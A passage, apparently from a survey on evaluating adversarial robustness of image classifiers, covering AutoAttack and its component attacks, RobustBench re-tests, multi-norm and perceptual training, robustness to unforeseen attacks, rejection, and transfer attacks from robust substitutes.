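- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the attack has not found a higher loss since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found so far. At a budget of 8/255, for example, the first steps are 16/255. If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raise the loss, the attack continues from its best point with steps of 8/255.

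Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It did worse mainly on networks with masked gradients, where very large fixed steps worked best. The average gain was small, with Auto-PGD reducing accuracy to 54.0% and the best single version of PGD reducing it to 54.8%. Changing Auto-PGD's loss lowered average accuracy further, to 48.5%.

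### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

That second loss is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w-z_y}{h_1-h_3}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, w is the highest logit of any wrong class, and h_1 and h_3 are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and is positive when it does not.

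Suppose a network's logits for a picture of a cat are 110 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and −40 for "deer". The DLR loss is −110/150, or −0.73. Dividing every logit by 10 gives −11/15, the same value, because the factor cancels, whereas the plain margin loss would change from −110 to −11. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the DLR loss unchanged, because the formula contains only differences between logits. Since rescaling doesn't change the DLR loss for any image, it doesn't change the gradient either, so very large logits alone can't stall the attack.

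AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class t at a time and also uses the fourth-highest logit, h_4:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t-z_y}{h_1-\tfrac12\,(h_3+h_4)}$$

The test runs the targeted loss once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On the network trained with MMA, which increases each image's distance to the decision boundary, the untargeted loss left 50.3% accuracy even with five random starts, while the targeted loss left 41.7%.

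### FAB and Square Attack

Both versions of Auto-PGD look for the highest loss within the budget. FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the difference between two logits as linear near the current image, so that the boundary between the two classes becomes flat. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance to that flat boundary is

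$$\frac{|z_y-z_t|}{\|\nabla_x(z_y-z_t)\|_1}$$

If the logits differ by 2 and the absolute values of the gradient's components add up to 80, the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.025, or about 6.4/255. Because the real boundary is curved, FAB moves towards it, recalculates, and repeats. AutoAttack counts the image as broken if the smallest successful change fits within the budget.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. At each try, it changes a randomly placed square of the image, pushing the values to the edge of the budget. It keeps the change if the network's scores show an improvement and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the search moves from coarse changes to fine ones. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image. Masked gradients can't mislead this search, although a bumpy loss surface can still slow it.

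The four attacks fail on different networks. On one network in Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.5%, while the version with the DLR loss reduced it to zero. On the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

### What the original re-test found

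Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 networks from 35 defence papers. Of the 49 networks without random components, 48 had lower accuracy than their papers reported. Thirteen fell by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. The other scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its developers had obtained using PGD with 180 restarts.

Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at exactly 8/255, sixteen ended up within six points of their published accuracy, while the other nine lost between 11 and 40 points. Mądry and colleagues' network was among the sixteen, falling from 47.0% to 44.0%. Papers had claimed record robustness for several of the other nine, but these turned out to be weaker than this older network.

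Croce and Hein could test only networks whose developers supplied a model or code, and they retrained some of them. Their results therefore don't give a failure rate for all published defences. Still, they show that ordinary PGD tests often overstated robustness by a few percentage points, even when nothing was badly wrong.

### RobustBench's rules and warnings

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned this kind of re-test into a permanent leaderboard. They accept only classifiers on which a standard test is likely to work:

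- The gradient with respect to the pixels must generally not be zero.
- The same input must always give the same output.
- The classifier must not run an optimisation loop each time it processes an image.

These rules exclude the kinds of defence that most often needed specially designed attacks, including any that work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage research on them. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the maintainers test themselves. They may temporarily list results without a network, but mark them as unverified.

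For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the perturbation budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Each entry shows accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. The lowest accuracy is the one to quote, because it is the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the three gradient-based attacks. A black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack also prints a warning if the network seems to break one of the three rules.

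*VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for leaving out ordinary networks, which readers need to tell how much clean accuracy a robust network has lost. The criticism is mostly fair, because the CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes only one ordinary network, a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.8% clean accuracy, as a reference for dozens of designs.

### Published figures beside the re-tests

Readers can use RobustBench to check some of the CIFAR-10 results that Bai and colleagues collected in their survey. All figures below are for a budget of 8/255. The fourth column gives the original claim as Croce and Hein recorded it.

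| Method | Attack in the survey | Survey | Original claim | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-AT | PGD, 100 steps | 46.19% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| MMA | PGD, 100 steps | 47.18% | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| Robust self-training (Carmon and colleagues) | PGD, 10 steps | 63.10% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Unlabelled data (Alayrac and colleagues) | FGSM | 62.18% | 56.30% | 56.03% |
| Hypersphere embedding | PGD, 500 steps | 60.75% | — | 53.74% |

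For Free-AT and MMA, the survey's figures match the original claims, so those claims were probably too high by 4.7 and 5.7 points. Carmon and colleagues' own claim was lower than the survey's figure, so the overestimate is 3.0 points instead of 3.6. Nearly all of the apparent drop of more than six points for Alayrac and colleagues comes from the survey's choice of an FGSM result. Their own claim was only 0.3 points too high.

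Hypersphere embedding, from *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020), rescales a network's final features and weights to a fixed length. Its drop of 7.0 points is the largest in the table and the least certain. The leaderboard entry is a WideResNet-34-20, whereas Bai and colleagues list only a "Wide ResNet". If these are different networks, the attack did not cause all of the drop.

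The TRADES results show how misleading an unmatched comparison can be. The survey's 84.03% and RobustBench's 53.08% come from different networks, trained with weights of 1 and 6 respectively on the robustness term. The first network has 88.64% clean accuracy, so the attack used to get 84.03% fooled it on only about 5% of the images it normally classifies correctly. A single FGSM step reduces the same network's accuracy to 56.38%.

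Further results from Zhang and colleagues suggest why. DeepFool, an older attack, left 84.49% accuracy on this network when it searched for changes with a small Euclidean length. This search can change a few pixels by more than the ℓ∞ budget allows, so those changes don't count. The Carlini and Wagner attack behind the 84.03% probably had the same problem, since its best-known version also minimises Euclidean length. The 84.03% therefore measures how poorly one attack suited the budget. For the network on the leaderboard, Croce and Hein give the original claim as 56.43%, so the real overestimate is about 3.4 points.

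Even that comparison has a small mismatch, because RobustBench tested TRADES with a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020) lists a TRADES network with the same clean accuracy and 52.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.44 points below the RobustBench result. A budget of exactly 8/255 might explain the difference, which would be enough to move TRADES down two places in the April 2026 ranking.

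### Where AutoAttack overstates robustness

On conventional adversarially trained networks, stronger tests have hardly improved on AutoAttack. For 11 of the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, the developers added another strong attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. AutoAttack does much worse on networks with unusual components:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Original network without the defence |
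|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | — |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal values. In the stronger attack on it, testers ran Auto-PGD and replaced that step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. The neural ODE defence adds a block that solves a differential equation. Testers attacked it by running Auto-PGD on the original network and using the resulting images against the defended one. For k-winners-take-all, they gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one.

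Under AutoAttack, each of the first three defences seems between 1.0 and 4.7 points more robust than the network it builds on, but under the stronger attack in the last column, each is between 0.6 and 2.4 points less robust. Anyone who proposes an add-on should therefore report the original network's robustness beside it and look for an attack that gets around the new part.

The warning flagged only some of these cases. RobustBench marks the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all results as potentially unreliable, but not the two MeanSparse results. Even when Square Attack does no better than the gradient-based attacks, all of these attacks may have missed the same adversarial examples.

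### Small images and a single budget

Most of this evidence comes from images of 32 × 32 pixels, such as those in CIFAR-10. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, its ℓ∞ leaderboards had 63 entries for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. A typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each value by the same amount would therefore shift the score 49 times as far for the ImageNet input, if the average weight stayed the same. Real networks can learn smaller weights, but the example shows why the same perturbation budget does not mean the same thing at every image size.

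RobustBench uses a perturbation limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and applies it at whatever resolution the network takes. Croce and colleagues treat resolution as a design choice, but acknowledge that this makes the attacker's options "not fully comparable" between defences. Testing also takes a lot of computing time, so they use a fixed sample of 5,000 ImageNet images. On one graphics card, AutoAttack took nearly 12 hours to test a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

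Testing at a single budget also doesn't show how robustness changes with the size of the attack. For example, suppose two networks are tested on the same five images. In units of 1/255, the smallest changes that fool network A are 9, 9, 9, 10 and 10, and those that fool network B are 2, 4, 14, 16 and 20. At a budget of 8/255, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 60%. At 12/255, A has 0% and B still has 60%.

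Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose measuring the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change to each image that fools the model. One of these is a new version of Auto-PGD that tightens the budget after each success and loosens it after each failure. For each image, they keep the smallest change that any attack found. The robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose smallest change is larger than that budget.

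Running every attack at full length would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues build a smaller set of attacks step by step. At each step they give more computation to the attack that most improves the average result per extra pass through the network. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had automated the choice of attacks, but only for one fixed computing budget. Scionis and colleagues chose their sets using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with up to 12,000 passes per image.

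Over the whole ℓ∞ curve, their largest set of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets it did so on only five, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average. Under the ℓ2 norm, the new set was at least as strong on all 13 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. However, it contains only gradient-based attacks, with no counterpart to Square Attack for networks with masked gradients, so for now it complements AutoAttack rather than replacing it.

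Their evidence against single-budget rankings is strongest for the ℓ2 norm, where 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, they found only one pair of networks, on ImageNet, whose order reversed beyond the standard budget. Changes in rank can also exaggerate the problem. Near a budget of zero, the ranking reflects clean accuracy, and at very large budgets all the networks have close to 0% accuracy, so small differences can move a network several places.

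Scionis and colleagues also reduce each curve to one score. They divide the area under it by the area for an imaginary network that combines the best result on every image. The area equals the average size of the smallest successful change. In the example, the averages are 9.4 for A, 11.2 for B and 13.6 for the combination, so A scores 69% and B scores 82%. B ranks first by this score, although it is much worse than A at 8/255. The score counts every size of attack equally, so the curve is more useful to someone who knows the limit they care about and can read it there.

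### Sampling error and combined attacks

A test on a limited number of images has a sampling error. If the true robust accuracy is p and the test uses n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. The usual 95% range extends about twice as far on each side, giving 50% ± 3.1 points for 1,000 images and 50% ± 1.0 points for 10,000. The 1,000 images that Scionis and colleagues used for each network are therefore too few to distinguish networks whose accuracies differ by one point, unless the networks are compared image by image.

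Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Suppose one network has 60% robust accuracy and another has 61%, each measured on 10,000 images. If the networks were tested on separate images, the 95% range for the difference would be about ±1.4 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Now suppose both were tested on the same images, and only the first network is robust on 500 of them and only the second on 600. The standard error of the difference is then about √1,100 / 10,000, or 0.33 points. The 95% range shrinks to ±0.65 points, so the one-point lead is probably real for these two networks.

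Repeating AutoAttack does not reduce this error. When Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds, the results for one CIFAR-10 network had a standard deviation of only 0.016 points. This shows that the test is repeatable, but it does not measure how the result would vary with other images or a retrained network.

Combining attacks also requires results for each image. If two attacks leave a network with accuracies a and b, and its clean accuracy is c, the combined accuracy lies between a + b − c and the smaller of a and b. For example, with 80% clean accuracy and 60% under each attack, the combined accuracy is 40% if the attacks break entirely different images and 60% if they break the same ones.

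In the 40% case, with 100 images, AutoAttack would run the second attack only on the 60 that the network still classified correctly after the first. The network would classify 40 of those 60 correctly after the second attack, which is 67%, but the accuracy to report is 40% because it covers all 100 images. Combining the attacks hardly lowered the TRADES network's accuracy, which was 53.10% under the targeted DLR attack alone and 53.08% under all four.

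### What a credible report states

- The norm, the exact budget and the scale of the pixel values, with the image resolution at which the budget applies.
- The exact network tested, any extra or generated training data, and how the developers chose the final version without using test images.
- The clean accuracy, beside that of an ordinarily trained network of the same design.
- The number of test images and how the testers selected them, with the sampling error.
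- The version of AutoAttack, any changes to its settings, and every warning it printed.
- The accuracy after each attack and after all of them combined, as a share of all test images.
- For any unusual component, the result of an attack designed for it, and the result for the same network without the component.
- Robust accuracy at several budgets, including some above the one used in training.
- The number of training runs and the spread of their results.
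- For each rival method, whether the figure comes from a new test or an earlier paper, and which network, attack and budget produced it.
- A file with the result for every image, so that others can combine attacks and compare networks directly.

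## Robustness to attacks the model was not trained on

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from attacks that stay within the same limits as the training attack, but real attackers can ignore those limits. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads.

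### What "unknown" can mean

An attack can be new to a network in several ways:

- The attacker keeps to the same norm and budget but searches better than the training attack did. AutoAttack mainly tests for this, and PGD-trained networks usually lose only a few points.
- The attacker uses a larger budget, such as 12/255 against a network trained at 8/255.
- The attacker uses another norm.
- The attacker makes a change that no norm describes well, such as a rotation, a colour shift, artificial snow or a printed patch.
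- The attacker builds the altered image on a different network and carries it over. The change may lie within the training budget, but it comes from gradients that the training attack never used.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compare the set of attacks a defender knows during training with the set that occurs afterwards. The defender has full knowledge if the sets are the same, partial knowledge if they overlap, and no knowledge if they have nothing in common. A defender who trains a model against imperceptible noise and then faces patches has no knowledge in this sense. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classifiers, because attackers can use known attacks as well as invent new ones.

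### How little the norms overlap

Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, three and a half times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. That ℓ2 limit allows an attacker to change a single value by about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A change within both limits can move at most 254 of the image's 3,072 values, or 8%, by the full 8/255.

The ℓ∞ set is a cube in 3,072 dimensions and the ℓ2 set is a ball. The ball extends past the middle of every face of the cube, while the cube's corners lie far outside the ball. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget changes most values by the maximum allowed, so its training images lie near the corners and don't include large changes to only a few values.

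For other changes, the norms match what a person sees even less well. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every value changes by its full range. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of 55, but a person sees the same stripes.

### How far robustness carries over

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack. Three used the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The other two were a JPEG attack, which altered the image's compressed form, and an elastic attack, which warped the image by moving its pixels smoothly over short distances. They tested the trained networks against 32 attacks, with six or seven sizes of each kind.

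Training against large warps generally made networks more accurate under large warps but less accurate under every other kind of attack. Training with ℓ2 attacks worked better than training with ℓ∞ attacks, giving slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy under the other four kinds.

These comparisons depend on the sizes of the attacks. A network trained with ℓ2 attacks can look robust to warping if the tester tries only small warps, and larger ones then reveal that it is not. Kang and colleagues therefore built their later benchmark, ImageNet-UA, on six sizes of each attack. A network's score against attack A is

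$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the tested network's accuracy under the attack at size ε_k, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack achieved. If the six ATA values add up to 300 points and the tested network's six accuracies add up to 150, the score is 50. The overall score averages the scores for six attacks that the defender should not use in training: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of small wavy patches). The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks on the 100 classes.

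| Training attack | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training helps against attacks it did not include, since every network trained this way scores at least twice as high on the held-out attacks as the one trained without it. But raising the ℓ∞ budget stops helping at about 4/255 and then lowers the held-out score. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rises by 6.5 points while the held-out score falls by 4.7, so a developer who chose the budget by ℓ∞ tests alone would pick a network that is weaker against other attacks.

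Models can get some of the gain without training on any attack. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the held-out score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. That is still less than half of what ℓ2 training achieved.

A later and larger version of the benchmark, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, first posted in 2019), has nineteen attacks, eight of which make up the main test. Each attack runs PGD on hidden variables that control a visible effect. The "wood" attack, for example, overlays wood-like rings and adjusts the inputs to the waves that draw them. A norm limits the change to the hidden variables rather than the change to the pixels. The score is the unweighted average of accuracy under the eight main attacks, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

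By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 1.6%, one trained with ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 scores 10.0%, and one trained with ℓ2 attacks scores 13.9%. Newer networks do much better even without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 19.2% on the eight unforeseen attacks, although an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 reduces its accuracy to zero. DINOv2, a large transformer trained on unlabelled images, scores 27.7%. A smaller transformer with adversarial training scores 25.8%, and its clean accuracy is nine points lower than DINOv2's. These networks differ in size and training data, so the results do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, but they do show that an ℓ∞ score is a poor guide to robustness against other changes.

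### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested two ways. The "max" strategy attacks each training image with every kind of attack and trains only on the version with the highest loss. The "average" strategy trains on all the versions.

They first proved that a single classifier can't always withstand two kinds of attack. Their proof uses the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the 100 weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, from 1 to −1, but would need a budget of 60 to reverse all the weak ones:

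| Classifier uses | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Tramèr and Boneh showed that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, so none does better than giving every input the same label.

Photographs turned out to be less extreme. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2,000/255, which is enough to move seven values by their full range. In a separate experiment they combined the ℓ∞ attack with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to three pixels. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands both kinds of attack on it:

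| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1% | — |
| Rotation only | — | 0.0% |
| Average strategy | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Max strategy | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row gives the accuracy of the weaker of the two specialised networks. No network could exceed this figure if each specialist were the best possible against its own attack. Training on both kinds of attack comes within about five points of it. The results of the two strategies are too close to show which is better on 1,000 test images.

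These results contradict Bai and colleagues, who called combining norms in training useless. Compared with ℓ∞ training, the max strategy raised accuracy against the pair of norms from 16.4% to 61.1%, and it beat the better of the two models trained on a single norm by eight points. The claim is closer to the truth for attacks not used in training. When Kang and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together, the score on their six held-out attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9, and training took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training alone.

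Training against several norms at once does not always make a network robust even to attacks in those norms. On MNIST, separate networks can withstand ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three had only about 50% accuracy against them. This was partly due to gradient masking. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, as Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network does. An ℓ2 attack can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel gets there, so PGD does not find the attack. The network therefore had a low training loss without being robust, and only attacks that use no gradients exposed the weakness.

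An attacker can also blend two kinds of change, for example by rotating an image by half the permitted angle and adding half the permitted noise. Such blends lowered the max-trained network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Blending ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise did less damage, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. A roughly linear network would show this difference. If full ℓ∞ noise shifts a linear score by 3 and full ℓ1 noise shifts it by 2, a half-and-half blend shifts it by 2.5, which is less than ℓ∞ noise alone. This argument doesn't apply to rotation, which doesn't add a fixed amount to each pixel.

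### Cheaper ways to cover several norms

The max strategy runs a complete attack for every kind of change, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of kinds. Multi-steepest descent, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019), builds a single attack instead. At each step it computes one gradient, tries the best step for each norm from the current point, returns each result to that norm's allowed set, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The attack can therefore combine ℓ1 and ℓ∞ steps, which separate attacks can't do.

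It is unclear how much multi-steepest descent improves on the max strategy. Maini and colleagues compared their networks with Tramèr and Boneh's published results, but they attacked their own networks without random restarts because they believed Tramèr and Boneh had used none. Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10, so the comparison favours multi-steepest descent.

Croce and Hein reduced the cost further by starting from a network that is already robust in one norm and fine-tuning it for a few epochs. They trained only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, because robustness to these two gives some ℓ2 robustness as well. A linear classifier shows why. Suppose its weight vector is w and an image's score lies m above the decision boundary. An ℓ∞ attack with budget a lowers the score by a‖w‖₁, and an ℓ1 attack with budget b lowers it by b‖w‖∞. If the classifier withstands both, m is larger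 than either amount, so

$$m^2 \;>\; ab\,\|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty \;\ge\; ab\,\|w\|_2^2$$

The Euclidean distance to the boundary is m/‖w‖₂, which must then exceed √(ab). With Tramèr and Boneh's budgets of 4/255 and 2,000/255, this is 0.35, or 70% of the usual ℓ2 budget, without any ℓ2 training. Deep networks only roughly follow the linear argument, but the small effect of blending ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise suggests that the argument holds fairly well near the data. This protection does not extend to rotation or warping.

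### Perceptual training and a wider test

Another approach replaces the norms with a measure of how different two images look. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations two images produce in a neural network. The training attack searches for the change that raises the loss most while keeping this distance below a limit. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the changes within this limit closely approximate the set of all changes that fool a model but that people can't perceive. If so, one training attack would cover noise, warping and colour shifts.

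In MultiRobustBench, an independent test, Dai and colleagues attacked sixteen CIFAR-10 networks with nine kinds of image change at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. For each attack, they divided each network's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. They ranked the networks by the average of these ratios, as a percentage, and separately by the lowest ratio.

A network trained on three norms with extra data had the best average, 67.8. A network trained only with ℓ2 attacks and a million synthetic images came second at 65.4. It scored higher than a network trained on the same three norms without extra data, which averaged 63.5. Perceptually trained networks ranked between fourth and sixth, with clean accuracy of only about 72%.

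Perceptual training led the worst-case ranking, but with very low scores. The plain version scored 3.04, and a version with an added penalty, from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), scored 3.30. Since the specialised network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means that at least one attack left the network with no more than 3.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. A network trained without any attack came third with 2.47, so the differences at the top of this ranking mean little. The benchmark also includes LPIPS attacks, which gives perceptual training a slight advantage.

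The sixteen networks did worst against attacks that warp the image. On elastic attacks, the best of them averaged 38.5% of the specialised networks' accuracy. On a related attack that moves individual pixels, the best averaged 50.4%.

Some advice for robustness under a single norm did not carry over to unseen attacks. When Dai and colleagues varied one factor at a time in perceptual training, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 generally did better than larger networks on both clean images and the set of attacks. Longer training raised the average score across attacks but lowered the worst score, because the models became less robust to elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average to 69.1 and left the worst score about the same.

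### Rejecting doubtful inputs

A classifier can also reject inputs on which its confidence is low. In 2020, Stutz and colleagues proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which teaches a network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. The training target for an unaltered image of a cat is "cat" with full confidence, and at the edge of the ℓ∞ budget it is 10% for each of the ten classes. The method is meant to keep confidence low beyond the region used in training, so that the classifier also rejects attacks with larger budgets or other norms. However, the training loss does not ensure this, and an attacker can search directly for altered images that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

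A related method shows where rejection can fail. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, left an ordinary classifier unchanged and trained a second network to check its answers. The system rejects an image if the second network gives too little probability to the first one's answer, with a threshold that rejects about 5% of clean images. They trained the checker only on PGD examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the checker, when the attacker targeted both networks:

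| Attack | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ (used in training) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Auto-PGD, ℓ∞ | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then PGD, ℓ∞ | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Searching the same set in a different way had almost no effect. The ℓ2 attack got past the checker nearly every time on the first two datasets, but on STL-10, which contains larger photographs, it did worse than the ℓ∞ attacks.

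The budgets probably explain much of this pattern. The ℓ2 limit was 3.0 on all three datasets. On a 32 × 32 picture, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so the ℓ2 attacker could make every change available to the ℓ∞ attacker and many more. STL-10 pictures are normally 96 × 96 pixels, where the same ℓ∞ limit allows lengths up to 5.2, so an ℓ2 limit of 3.0 excludes some of those changes. On the other two datasets, the experiment changed the norm and made the budget much larger at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

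Rejection reduced the damage, but more than half of the successful attacks went undetected even under the attack used in training. Rejection was therefore far from solving robustness to that attack, and further from solving robustness to unseen attacks.

### Adding attacks as they appear

In continual robust training, the developer expects to miss some attacks and updates the existing network when a new one appears, instead of training another from the beginning. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe this as a way to deal with evolving attackers. It saves computation compared with the max strategy, but the network stays vulnerable to a new attack until someone notices it and finds a way to generate training examples. An update can also make the network less robust to older attacks. Kang and colleagues' networks became less robust to the other four kinds of attack when trained on large warps, so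 the network should be retested against all the older attacks after each update.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) trained a defence on a list of known attacks for network intrusion detection rather than image classification. Network intrusion detection systems (NIDS) sort traffic into normal and malicious, and attackers alter malicious traffic so that it passes as normal. Alatawi generated adversarial samples with eight attacks on one neural network and tested them on fifteen detection models. An ensemble with adversarial training cut the attacks' average success rate from 41% to 3%.

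That is a large gain, but the average could hide a weak spot. If all eight attacks count equally, seven that never succeed and one that succeeds 24% of the time would also average 3%. Alatawi's review of earlier work found that the benefit of adversarial training varied with the type of attack, the model and the data. For example, it helped several kinds of neural network against FGSM but did little against the same attack for models based on generative networks. Alatawi's system also has a second stage that names the type of attack, but it can only name types from its training list. All the samples came from a single source network, so the 3% does not show how well the ensemble would resist a direct attack.

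### Attacks built on robust networks

An attacker without access to a network can build adversarial examples on a substitute, and adversarial training makes a network a better substitute. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 ImageNet architectures with Free-AT and obtained ordinary versions of the same designs. For the main test, they built attacks on four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones, in both versions, with 2,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the average accuracy of the target networks, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

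| Attack built on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Each column compares attacks on the same targets from substitutes that differ only in their training. Switching to robust substitutes lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 35 points and that of ordinary targets by six. Robust substitutes also worked better when the attack passed between convolutional networks and transformers, so a shared architecture can't be the main reason for their advantage. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features and so to share a weakness.

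The way a substitute is trained can also make attacks less effective. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) examines why slight adversarial training makes a network a better substitute, and also tests other kinds of training. With a budget of 8/255, attacks built on an ordinary substitute fooled a ResNet-50 79.9% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the substitute was trained with strong mixup, which blends pairs of images.

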